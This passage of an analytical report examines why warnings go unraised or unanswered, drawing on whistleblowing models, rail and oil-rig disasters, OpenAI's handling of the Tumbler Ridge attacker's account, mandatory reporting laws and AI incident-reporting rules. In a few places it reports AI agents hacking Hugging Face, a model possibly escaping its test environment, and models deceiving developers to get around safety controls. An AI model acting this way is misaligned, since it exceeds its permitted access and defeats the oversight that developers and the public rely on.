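4. At the borderline, the expected gain and loss are equal: (1 − s) × (Bθ − k − h) = s × D. This gives θ = [k + h + D × s/(1 − s)]/B.

Suppose B and k are 1, and h and D are 2. If managers require support from half of the colleagues, people speak up about problems with a seriousness of at least 5. Requiring 80% raises that threshold to 11, because each colleague is less confident that enough others will join in, though no less concerned about patients.

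Ercole's model reverses the volunteer's dilemma. People who expect others to act have more reason to join them, because a report with too little support fails and leaves its supporters exposed. Showing employees that colleagues share their concern could therefore discourage them from making a first report but encourage them to back an existing one.

The formula does not include the whistleblower's punishment. Protecting the whistleblower from dismissal makes a report more likely, but does not make colleagues more willing to confirm it. The number of reports can then rise while the number that managers uphold stays the same. Ercole recommends judging reforms by the number of reports upheld.

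Some colleagues go further and make complaints against the person who reported. An independent review at University Hospitals Birmingham found that both colleagues and managers labelled people who raised concerns as difficult or clinically weak. In the model, such complaints are easier to deter than silence because they leave a record that an investigator can trace to the people who made them.

Poor records can make matters worse when a new manager takes over, because the manager may find several old reports marked "unsubstantiated" without knowing whether anyone investigated them. Suppose half of all reports are really investigated, and 80% of reports are genuine in a hospital with a good reporting culture but only 40% in one with a poor culture. Each "unsubstantiated" entry then multiplies the odds that the culture is good by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After five such entries, the odds have fallen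 to about a quarter of what they were, even if previous managers had refused to investigate. The substantiation rates that hotline operators publish can be misread in the same way.

Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who support a report, modelled on the leniency that competition authorities offer to members of a cartel. In the example above, this would remove h and lower the borderline from 5 to 3. Ercole would also require hospitals to publish what happened to each report and whether later events proved it right. Ercole explains how such failures could arise but did not estimate any of the quantities from NHS data, so the argument cannot show how much silence comes from colleagues' expectations and how much from ordinary fear or doubt.

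### Warnings from inside AI companies

AI companies do not appear to publish hotline records that outsiders could compare with NAVEX's. The public evidence comes mainly from individual disputes, and campaigners wrote some of the main accounts. Karl Koch, who co-wrote two of them, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative. Amber Scorah, who co-wrote one, co-founded Psst, which also supports whistleblowers. Both organisations have a direct interest in the subject, but they also have more contact with people who have tried to report.

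Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount how the issue became public in 2024 in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also objected that whistleblower laws protected reports of illegal conduct, when many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

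Later in 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. Employees can learn from a written policy where to report a problem, but the policy works only if they trust the company not to find another reason to dismiss them. Two disputes in 2026 centered on whether a company had done this.

In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove whether such a dismissal was retaliation.

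OpenAI fired three more safety researchers in the autumn, two days after its president had signed a White House accord committing AI companies to work with an independent evaluator. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni dispute this and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

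*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Scorah and Alex Turner (2026), gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

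The public statements do not settle which account is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone for leaking confidential information, or it can use confidentiality as a pretext. The uncertainty alone may discourage other employees from reporting. If they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are permitted, the safest choice is to say less, even when the evaluator needs the information.

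Former employees have less to lose. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, testified before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026), an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, quotes him as saying that companies "are being extremely reckless given the stakes". He told the council that leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers did not assign. This is a judgement about the technology that other experts have to assess against the available research, whereas an allegation of fraud could be confirmed by a document.

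Staff can also warn the public through journalists without giving their names. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

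OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Two dozen sources are far more persuasive than one, but their accounts are not independent. Colleagues discuss the same test results and read the same internal messages, so one mistaken interpretation could reach many of them. Readers also cannot work out what share of staff agree, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But the companies' own leaders have expressed some of the same concerns in public. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Such statements make the broad concern more credible, but they do not confirm the claims about particular unreleased models.

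### Legal protection

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Private-sector workers are usually protected only if they report a particular type of wrongdoing, and most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned a government body in advance that a model might break out of its test environment and reach Hugging Face.

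California's SB 53 was written for AI. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it protects safety disclosures only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Before reporting, an employee would have to judge whether a poorly understood fault could cause harm on that scale. This is difficult, and may be impossible for someone who has seen only part of the evidence.

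Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI workers. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, covering contractors as well as employees. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own version of these protections. All three were still proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues judged that they got most things right but left significant gaps.

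These proposals would protect people who reasonably believe there is a danger, even if they are wrong. They would cover reports made inside or outside the company, and would bar companies from making employees agree in advance to settle disputes by private arbitration. The SEC already acts against companies that obstruct whistleblowers in finance. In fiscal 2024 it brought 11 such cases, including some over restrictive agreements like those the "Right to Warn" signatories complained about.

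Europe offers weak evidence that new laws can increase reporting. The median for organisations based in Europe rose from 0.53 to 0.63 reports per 100 employees between 2022 and 2023, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. NAVEX suggested that the EU's whistleblower directive, which requires many organisations to set up internal reporting channels, might be the reason. The figures do not show whether those organisations upheld more reports.

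Ercole's argument suggests that engineers might not confirm a colleague's warning about an AI model. They may have helped build the model and might worry about taking some of the blame. Legal protection for the first person to report would not remove that worry.

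## Accidents and incidents in which the alarm was not raised or not answered

Accident investigators reconstruct, sometimes to the second, what happened between a warning and the harm that followed. Hotline records and surveys rarely show this. In each of the four cases below, someone noticed a sign of trouble in time to act.

### Eschede, 1998

On 3 June 1998 a German high-speed train derailed near the town of Eschede and hit the supports of a road bridge at 200 km/h. The bridge fell on the carriages, and 101 people died. Socialstyrelsen's *Tågolyckan i Tyskland 1998* (2004), a report by Swedish observers, traces the accident to a crack in a wheel of the first carriage. The wheel's steel tyre broke about 6 km before the bridge, and the train kept going with the tyre hanging loose. The tyre caught in a set of points 200 metres before the bridge, and the carriage left the rails.

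Part of the tyre had come up through the floor of a compartment, between the seats of a passenger's wife and son. The passenger led them out, walked to the third carriage and told a conductor. The conductor said company policy required him to look at the damage before stopping the train. By the passenger's account, the walk back took about a minute, and the train crashed as the passenger was about to show him the damage.

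The passenger was allowed to stop the train without the conductor's permission. Wikipedia's *Talk:Eschede train disaster*, a discussion among the encyclopedia's editors, quotes the German regulation that passenger trains must have emergency brake handles within easy sight and reach. He hadn't noticed the handle in his own compartment, and he couldn't find one when he looked in the corridor. He had seen the problem, understood that it was serious and decided to act, and he failed only at sending the alarm.

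Braking would probably have helped. At 200 km/h the train took about 108 seconds to cover the 6 km. Socialstyrelsen gives an emergency braking distance of 2,300 metres from 250 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so the train needed roughly 1,500 metres to stop from 200 km/h. Pulling a handle within about 75 seconds of the tyre breaking would have stopped the train before the points. If the conductor heard about the metal a minute before the crash, the train still had more than 3 km to run, about twice the distance it needed to stop.

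This assumes that a train with a broken wheel could brake normally. One Wikipedia editor objects that hard braking might itself have derailed the train, perhaps into the path of an oncoming high-speed train. The oncoming train passed the bridge about two minutes before the crash, so the two trains probably met within a minute of the tyre breaking and could not have collided after that. A derailment in open country while the train was slowing would also probably have killed fewer people than one at full speed beside a bridge.

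In the two months before the accident, conductors and other train crew filed eight complaints about noise and vibration from the set of wheels that later failed. Nakao's *InterCity Express Accident* cites a report in Der Spiegel that a routine check the night before had found one wheel 1.1 mm out of true, when the limit was 0.6 mm. The maintenance crew assumed this would affect only ride comfort. The railway, Deutsche Bahn, had also stopped using more advanced wheel-testing equipment because it gave so many false alarms.

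The Swedish observers concluded that the fault was hard to detect and that human error played little part. The eight complaints are evidence against that view, but their weight depends on how many complaints a sound set of wheels received, and that figure does not seem to be public. Three engineers stood trial for manslaughter, but the trial did not settle the matter. DW's *German Court Abandons Rail Crash Trial* (2003) reports that the case ended after eight months because prosecutors and defence lawyers agreed that establishing whether the men were guilty would take too long.

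### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The conductor at Eschede wanted proof before he stopped the train. On the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, the companies had told every worker to stop any job that looked unsafe, but nobody stopped the job in time. Oil and gas burst out of the well on the night of 20 April 2010, and the explosions and fire killed 11 of the 126 people on board.

Stop-work authority gives everyone on site, from the cook to the rig manager, the power to stop work. Transocean, which owned the rig, described it as an obligation as well as a right, so on paper this was more than optional oversight. But the obligation applied to a worker who recognised a danger, and the official investigations describe people who convinced themselves that there was none.

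That afternoon and evening, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They reduced the pressure in the well and watched whether it built up again. In a sound well it would have stayed at zero, but in the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch. According to the presidential commission that reported in 2011, one supervisor was convinced that something was wrong, but his shift ended in the middle of the testing. The supervisor who replaced him attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", an explanation that experts later rejected. A manager from BP, the company in charge of the well, had doubts and asked for another test on a different pipe. No fluid flowed from that pipe, and the group accepted the result without explaining why the drill pipe still showed 1,400.

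At this point several people had seen the abnormal reading, and any of them could have stopped the work. Anyone who objected would have had to contradict an experienced colleague who had an explanation, on a job already weeks late and far over budget. Seeing the others stay calm also made the reading look less alarming, as research on bystanders would predict. In a survey of Transocean crews a few weeks earlier, 46% of respondents thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

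Stopping then would very likely have prevented the blowout, because the well was still full of heavy drilling mud, which held the oil and gas down. After accepting the test, the crew went on replacing the mud with lighter seawater. The pressure readings showed signs of trouble from about nine o'clock, but the crew did not try to close the well until mud was spilling onto the rig floor, less than ten minutes before the first explosion at 9:49. The federal offshore regulator listed the failure to stop work after repeated warnings among the contributing causes.

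The rig's chief electronics technician testified that managers had set the general alarm so that gas or fire would not trigger it automatically, because they did not want false alarms waking people at night. The staff on the bridge had to decide to sound it by hand, and did so only after the explosions had begun.

### Clapham Common, 2023

At Clapham Common station in London, passengers used the alarm within seconds of the train moving off, and the difficulties began after that. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes the incident.

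At about 17:42 on 5 May 2023, a London Underground train pulled into a station with smoke rising from under its fourth car. Some passengers saw the smoke and stepped off. The train left with about 500 people on board, and somebody in the fourth car pulled the alarm almost immediately. On this type of train, the alarm automatically applies the brakes if any part of the train is still at a platform. The train stopped after 35 metres, with two cars in the tunnel and four beside the platform.

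The driver now had no good way to let people out, because opening the doors at the platform would also have opened the doors in the tunnel. Station staff could open individual doors from outside. One customer service assistant was on the way to the platform within a minute, but took almost four more minutes to start opening them.

| Time after the train stopped | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:54 | The assistant radios the station supervisor to report heavy smoke and gets no answer |
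| 2:17 | The assistant, now on the platform, asks the supervisor for permission to open the doors |
| 2:23 | Passengers have pressed two fire alarms on the platform, and a recorded message tells everyone to leave the station |
| 2:26 | Passengers begin to climb out through the doors between cars |
| About 2:45 | Somebody on the platform breaks a window, and people start climbing through it |
| 3:23 | The driver gets through to a signaller and reports that people are climbing out of windows |
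| 4:38 | The control room tells the assistant to open the doors, and the assistant starts at once |

By then about 100 passengers had got out on their own, and a few reported minor injuries. It could have been much worse, because the platform is only 3.7 metres wide and has a track on each side. A second train happened to be standing on the other track, so nobody could fall onto it.

Each member of staff was waiting for somebody else. The driver called the control room, found the controller busy with another incident, and kept trying to get instructions. The assistant called the supervisor five times. The supervisor was upstairs closing the station gates, as the evacuation plan required, and heard only part of one message over the noise from the street. London Underground's rule book allowed the assistant to open the doors in an emergency without asking, but it did not define an emergency,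 and staff had learned in training that they always needed permission.

The driver had also misjudged the alarm. The driver made out something over the intercom about a burning smell and smoke, and took it for "brake dust", the staff's name for the smell and smoke from hot brake equipment. Station staff received reports of smoke at Clapham Common every week, and the cause was often brake dust. The driver therefore treated the alarm as routine and did not press the mayday button, which would have moved the call up the controller's queue. Passengers in other cars had pulled their alarms too, but the driver did not speak to them and made no announcement to the train for about four and a half minutes.

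The driver was right that there was no fire. Firefighters found none, and engineers traced the smell to dirt and grinding paste heating up on a brake component. Staff who measured the alarm by its precision would have counted it as false, but passengers had no way of knowing that and were breaking windows to get out. London Underground's risk model also left out cases where people only believed there was a fire. It counted the danger of passengers escaping by themselves only in confirmed fires, which are very rare.

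A passenger who noticed the smoke might have prevented the whole problem by pulling an alarm before the train moved, when every door was at the platform and the driver could have opened them all. RAIB found that once the train had stopped in the wrong place, passengers became increasingly alarmed because nobody told them what was happening and they could see no effective action by staff. It doubts that sounding the evacuation message sooner would have helped, because the message told people to leave the station and those on the train were behind closed doors.

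London Underground had a similar incident in 2013. A passenger at Holland Park reported smoke, the train stopped partly outside the station, and about 13 people climbed out between the cars before staff opened the doors four minutes later. The company added the incident to its refresher training for drivers, then dropped it in 2016 when it cut that training from four days a year to one. The driver at Clapham Common qualified in 2019 and had never heard of it. RAIB's chief inspector, Andrew Hall, said that knowledge of the lessons "may well have begun to fade".

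*RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), a letter from the rail regulator, sets out the procedure that took effect on 7 April 2025. Whenever an alarm stops a train partly outside a platform, the driver must first make an announcement to the whole train, then repeat it regularly and use the mayday button. London Underground wanted to remove the driver's discretion because drivers had worried about making unnecessary emergency calls. In effect, the change turned the driver's power to call for urgent help into a duty, and the driver no longer has to judge whether the smoke is serious before calling.

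The company did not make the same change for station staff. It kept the existing rules on opening doors from outside while consultants studied the risk, because in 2024 two trains had moved off with doors open after staff used the device incorrectly. There is a case for treating the two powers differently, since a door wrongly opened could kill somebody, while an unnecessary mayday call takes up a few minutes of a controller's time. But until the rules change, a station assistant facing the same smoke could still lose time asking for permission.

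### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker, 2025

London Underground's controllers did not know how serious the situation had become. OpenAI staff discussed the warning at length and decided not to pass it on.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had known about the attacker's ChatGPT account since June 2025. The company's automated monitoring had flagged conversations that described gun violence, and about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged managers to tell the Canadian police. Managers banned the account but chose not to contact the police.

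No member of the public had reported anything, since only the user and the company could see the conversations. Software raised the first alarm and employees raised the second, and both went to the employees' managers. The managers could choose whether to report the user to the police, because Canadian law allowed OpenAI to do so but did not require it. Any employee who disagreed with the company's decision could have gone to the police alone, but only by defying the company and disclosing a user's private messages.

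OpenAI said that the account had not met its threshold for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Requiring the risk to be imminent excludes many cases, such as someone who writes about shooting people without naming a place or date, and who may be planning an attack months away or may be writing fiction. A strict threshold prevents many needless police visits, which can be frightening and occasionally dangerous for the people visited. But it also makes the company most likely to miss attackers at an early stage, when there is the most time to intervene.

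The ban closed the account but did not address the danger, and the user later opened a second account. Until someone connected the two, OpenAI could not follow what that person was writing. It found the second account only after the attack, when it contacted the police.

Under pressure from the Canadian government, OpenAI changed its procedure within weeks. It told ministers that it would no longer expect a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it referred the account. It also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. OpenAI said it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had applied then.

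It is much less clear that a referral would have prevented the attack than that braking would have helped at Eschede. The police already knew of the attacker. Officers had been to the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken away guns that they later returned. A report from OpenAI would have added that the attacker was writing about shooting people, and might have led them to check again for weapons. The attack came eight months after the ban, which was long enough for officers to have acted but also for any concern to have lapsed.

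The new threshold will also produce false alarms, a drawback that OpenAI does not disclose in its account of the change. If one in 5,000 of the accounts that meet the looser criteria belonged to somebody who would go on to attack people, the police would receive 4,999 other referrals for each one that mattered, and might come to treat them as Underground staff treated brake dust. One way to judge the 2026 change would be to count the referrals OpenAI makes and see what the police find when they follow them up.

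### Alarms that worked leave little record

All four cases are well documented because they ended badly or nearly did. If the conductor at Eschede had found a loose panel, he would have gone back to his rounds and nobody would have recorded it. The rule that he should look before stopping the train may have prevented many pointless stops, but we cannot tell how many from one disaster.

We need the missing number to judge the rule. Suppose passengers had brought conductors 1,000 reports of damage, and only one concerned a fault that would derail a train. A rule to stop at once would have caused 999 unnecessary stops, or 333 hours of delay at 20 minutes each. Most people would accept that to save 101 lives. If the ratio were one in a million, the delay would be about 333,000 hours, and the risk of stopping so many fast trains on busy lines would also become a serious concern. The accident reports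 don't show which ratio is closer to the truth.

Successes tend to enter the record by chance. The driver who took a burning express out of the Hokuriku Tunnel in 1969 is remembered mainly because of the fatal fire there three years later. If an employee on another rig stopped a job over a strange pressure reading, the well stayed under control and no commission interviewed the crew. Deepwater Horizon is therefore not evidence of how often stop-work authority succeeds.

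Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the warnings stand out more than they did at the time. The 1,400 on the gauge is now the most famous number of that night, but the crew saw it among many other readings. Several of the people who could have explained why they carried on, including the supervisor who offered the "bladder effect" as an explanation, died in the explosion, so their reasons come from colleagues' memories.

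Studying incidents without serious harm is a partial remedy, because they are more common and the witnesses survive. Nobody died at Holland Park or Clapham Common, but RAIB investigated both and could ask the driver and the assistant what they had been thinking. An AI company could study a sample of its flagged accounts in the same way, including those where it took no action and no harm followed.

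## What changes when a duty to report is added

Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account. After such cases, people often call for a law that would have made the report compulsory. Child protection and banking have had mandatory reporting laws for decades, and in both fields wider or stricter duties have led to many more reports. It is much less clear that they have helped the authorities find many more real cases.

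### Pennsylvania after the Sandusky case

Every US state has obliged some professionals to report suspected child abuse since the 1960s. In 2014, Pennsylvania extended the duty to almost any adult who works or volunteers with children, after it emerged that officials at Penn State University had known for years of allegations against the football coach Jerry Sandusky. The state also widened the definition of abuse and increased the penalties for failing to report, which now go up to ten years in prison.

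ProPublica and NBC News compared the five years after the change with the five years before. The earlier figures in the first two rows below are worked out from the increases they reported.

| Children in Pennsylvania | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect | About 116,000 | Nearly 200,000 |
| Confirmed by caseworkers | About 14,000 | About 20,000 |
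| Investigated as possible victims of sexual abuse | 29,766 | 42,366 |
| Confirmed as victims of sexual abuse | About 10,400 | About 10,400 |

Caseworkers investigated about 84,000 more children and confirmed about 6,000 more cases, or one for every 14 extra investigations, compared with about one in eight before the change. For sexual abuse, which had prompted the reform, they investigated 12,600 more children but confirmed no more victims, so the share confirmed fell from 35% to 25%.

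Todd Stephens, a state legislator who helped lead the reforms, defends them on the grounds that the 6,000 children might otherwise have had no help. Critics point to the far larger number of families who were investigated for nothing. The extra reports also made it harder for callers to get through to the hotline. The state had not set aside money to handle the reports, and in early 2015 officials estimated that four in ten callers hung up before anyone answered. Some who did get through admitted that they did not think a child was in danger and were reporting only to protect themselves from the new penalties.

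Comparing one state before and after a law gives only weak evidence of what the law caused. Pennsylvania changed the list of reporters, the definition of abuse and the penalties together, and the Sandusky trial might have led to more reports even without a new law. The rise in deaths and near-deaths from abuse, from 96 in 2014 to 194 in 2021, is also hard to attribute to the law. Some experts suspect that the surge in reports made serious cases harder to spot, but officials had also begun recording such cases more carefully, and the fentanyl epidemic was straining families and agencies.

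### Obliging every adult or only some professions

About 18 states require every adult to report, while the others require it only of people in listed professions, such as teachers and doctors. Researchers have compared the two groups of states several times.

- Krase and DeLong-Hamilton (2015), in *Comparing reports of suspected child maltreatment*, found no difference in the rate of reports or in their outcomes. States with a universal duty had proportionally more reports of neglect and fewer from school staff.
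- Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal Mandatory Reporting Policies and the Odds of Identifying Child Physical Abuse*, used data on 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. Investigators were less likely to confirm a report in states with a universal duty.
- Palusci and Vandervort (2014), in *Universal reporting laws and child maltreatment report rates in large U.S. counties*, found more reports in counties with a universal duty, but most of the extra confirmed cases were of neglect.
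- Child Trends, a research organisation, looked at neglect in national data for 2019 and found that mandated reporting policies did not, overall, make reports more accurate.

Most of these studies look at a single point in time. States also differ in how they define neglect, which calls they investigate and how much proof they require, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the duty or be mistaken for one. Following the same counties as their laws change gives better evidence. Palusci, Vandervort and Lewis (2016) did this for 2000 to 2010 in *Does changing mandated reporting laws improve child maltreatment reporting in large U.S. counties?* and found that universal duties were associated with more reports and more confirmed cases. The evidence is mixed, but more of it counts against a universal duty than for it.

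The studies do not count the abused children whom nobody reported. They also cannot show what would happen without any duty, because every state requires at least some professionals to report. A duty on a particular profession may work better than one on everybody. When the Australian state of New South Wales required school staff to report suspected sexual assault, teachers made significantly more reports, and investigators verified the same share as before.

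A universal duty may also change little because few people know about it, and reporting is optional in practice for those who don't. Research from the University of New Hampshire found that public awareness was lacking, and Pennsylvania rarely prosecutes people for failing to report.

Even professionals who know the law have to decide what counts as suspicion. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared doctors in the United States, who must report, with doctors in Germany, who need not. They concluded that inconsistencies in each doctor's threshold for suspicion influenced reporting more than the law did.

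A duty to report can also stop people from talking to whoever has it. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed dozens of poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut, and some avoided asking for public assistance because they feared that staff would report them. Similarly, if an AI company's safety officer had to pass every concern to a regulator, engineers might stop mentioning doubts they had not yet checked.

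### The "crying wolf" model

Banks in many countries must report customers they suspect of money laundering, and can be fined if they don't. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how such fines can make the reports useless. Its model has one bank, one government and a transfer that may be laundering.

1. The bank can pay to examine the transfer. If it does, it gets a signal that the transfer looks suspicious or looks innocent. The signal is usually right but never certain.
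2. The bank then decides whether to file a report, which costs it c. The government learns only whether there is a report, and cannot tell how suspicious the bank was.
3. The government investigates harder where laundering is more likely. It investigates a transfer that nobody reported with probability I₀.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank F. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.
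5. Suppose a transfer that looks innocent still has a probability β₀ of being laundering. If the bank keeps quiet about it, it expects to lose β₀ × I₀ × F. Once F is higher than c/(β₀ × I₀), filing a report is cheaper, and the bank reports everything.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and has a signal that is right 90% of the time. The bank will find 1,080 transfers suspicious, and 90 of those will be laundering. Of the 8,920 that look innocent, ten will be laundering, or one in 892. If the government investigates 1% of unreported transfers and a report costs $100 in staff time, the bank will report every transfer once the fine for failing to report laundering is above about $8.9 million.

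| | Bank reports only suspicious transfers | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a report is about laundering | 1 in 12 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the government investigates a reported transfer | 74% | 9% |
| Laundering caught, out of 100 cases | 67 | 9 |

The government would also catch nine with no reports, because a report on every transfer does not help it decide where to look. A fine that is too low also fails, because the bank would then save money by not examining transfers. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and later fall.

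Takáts reaches two counterintuitive conclusions. A government might need to charge banks a fee for each report so that they hold back the weak ones. Fines for failing to report should also be lower when the crime is more harmful, because the government investigates those crimes harder and a bank that keeps quiet is already more likely to be caught.

### What happened to banks' reports

The United States introduced suspicious activity reports in 1996. Takáts cites figures showing that fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, while estimates of the amount laundered were steady. In 2005 FinCEN, the agency that receives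 the reports, complained that institutions were filing them whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

This fits the model but does not prove it. Prosecutors had other work after the attacks of September 2001, and the number of cases they bring depends on many things besides the quality of banks' reports. The figures are also more than twenty years old.

A study of Italian banks has a stronger design. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks. Inspections led to more reports, especially when the authority took further action, and the increase was not limited to poor reports. The two results are compatible if Italian banks had been reporting too little, because in Takáts's model extra pressure helps until the fine gets too high.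 The Italian authority also examined how banks worked, which may encourage careful reporting more than the threat of a fine for each missed report.

The model's most pessimistic result holds only if reports carry no detail. Real reports do carry detail (the American form ran to three pages), so they keep some of their value if the receiver can sort them by strength of suspicion. Someone still has to sort them, as the curl developers found even though nobody was obliged to send them reports.

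### Who has a duty under AI law

AI laws put duties on companies and leave the public free to report or not. The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. It distinguishes deployers from providers, who develop a system or put it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 26* and *Article 73* pages set out the main duties of each. The National Law Review gives the deadlines for California's SB 53.

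| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need; monitor the system; suspend its use if it may present a risk; report serious incidents to the provider and authorities | Immediately, for serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
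| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

California's duty is already in force, and New York's begins on 1 January 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 26, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation did not postpone Article 73 but postponed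 the rules that define a high-risk system, so providers will probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

The EU and California deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident or discovers it, so a company that never looks for incidents may never have to report one. A reporting law without a duty to look would leave companies better off not knowing about incidents, and might discourage them from making it easy for users to complain. In Takáts's model, the government can fine a bank for not examining a transfer, which gives the bank a reason to examine it. The EU law addresses the problem by separately requiring deployers to monitor their systems.

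AI developers seem unlikely to flood regulators with reports as banks did, because there are few of them and they can describe an incident in full. California's threshold for reporting is also high. Its "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Borderline cases are more likely with deception. Developers may disagree about whether a model's false statement in a test was deceptive, and a cautious company might report every such statement.

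### Channels that the public may use

California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too, but does not require them to. According to Counsel Stack, which reproduces the statute, a report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Few outsiders could provide the last two. A chatbot user might see dangerous advice but would not usually know that someone had stolen a model or that it had evaded its developer's controls, so the channel is more likely to be useful to employees, contractors and outside researchers.

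No figures for this channel appear to be public yet. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of official reports, lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. It will cover incidents the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. Unless the office also publishes how many reports it received and who sent them, readers will not be able to tell what share were about real incidents or compare the public's reports with developers'.

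Outsiders will not be able to check the reports either. CalMatters (2025) explains that companies' incident reports are exempt from public records requests and go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed. This confidentiality may make companies more candid, but a member of the public who reports an incident may never find out whether the developer had already reported it.

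### A duty for a few and an option for everyone else

Putting the duty on a few named people while leaving everyone else free to report would avoid some of these difficulties. A named person cannot assume that somebody else will act. An organisation can also train that person, give them access to test results, and check afterwards what they did, which it cannot do for a million users. In the experiment with teams of AI agents, naming one safety lead worked much better than telling every agent that it was responsible.

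A duty on everyone could in theory also reduce silence. Suppose each person in Diekmann's game faces a penalty as large as the harm they suffer when nobody acts. That doubles b, so if the cost ratio was 0.1 before the penalty, the chance that a large group stays silent falls from about 10% to about 5%. But the penalty has to be credible, and a company could rarely prove that a particular user had recognised a fault and said nothing. If it could, frightened users would also report things they did not really suspect.

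People with a duty to report still need reports from everyone else. Suppose an overseer catches 70% of harmful faults and users report 30%. If the two catch faults independently, 21% get past both, compared with 30% that get past the overseer alone. The gain would be larger if users tended to notice what the overseer missed, such as a fault in a language the overseer doesn't speak.

Some campaigners would drop the duty on professionals as well. Richard Wexler, who heads an American group that seeks to reform child protection, argues that people could still call the hotline and that professionals would use their own judgement about when to do so. That argument is weaker for an AI company because a developer that reports its own model may lose sales, while a teacher usually has no financial reason to keep quiet about a parent.

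### Whether a named overseer can do the job

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin objects that laws require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can oversee anything. People trust automated systems too much, and their attention fades when they watch a machine that nearly always works. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet everyone followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe route.

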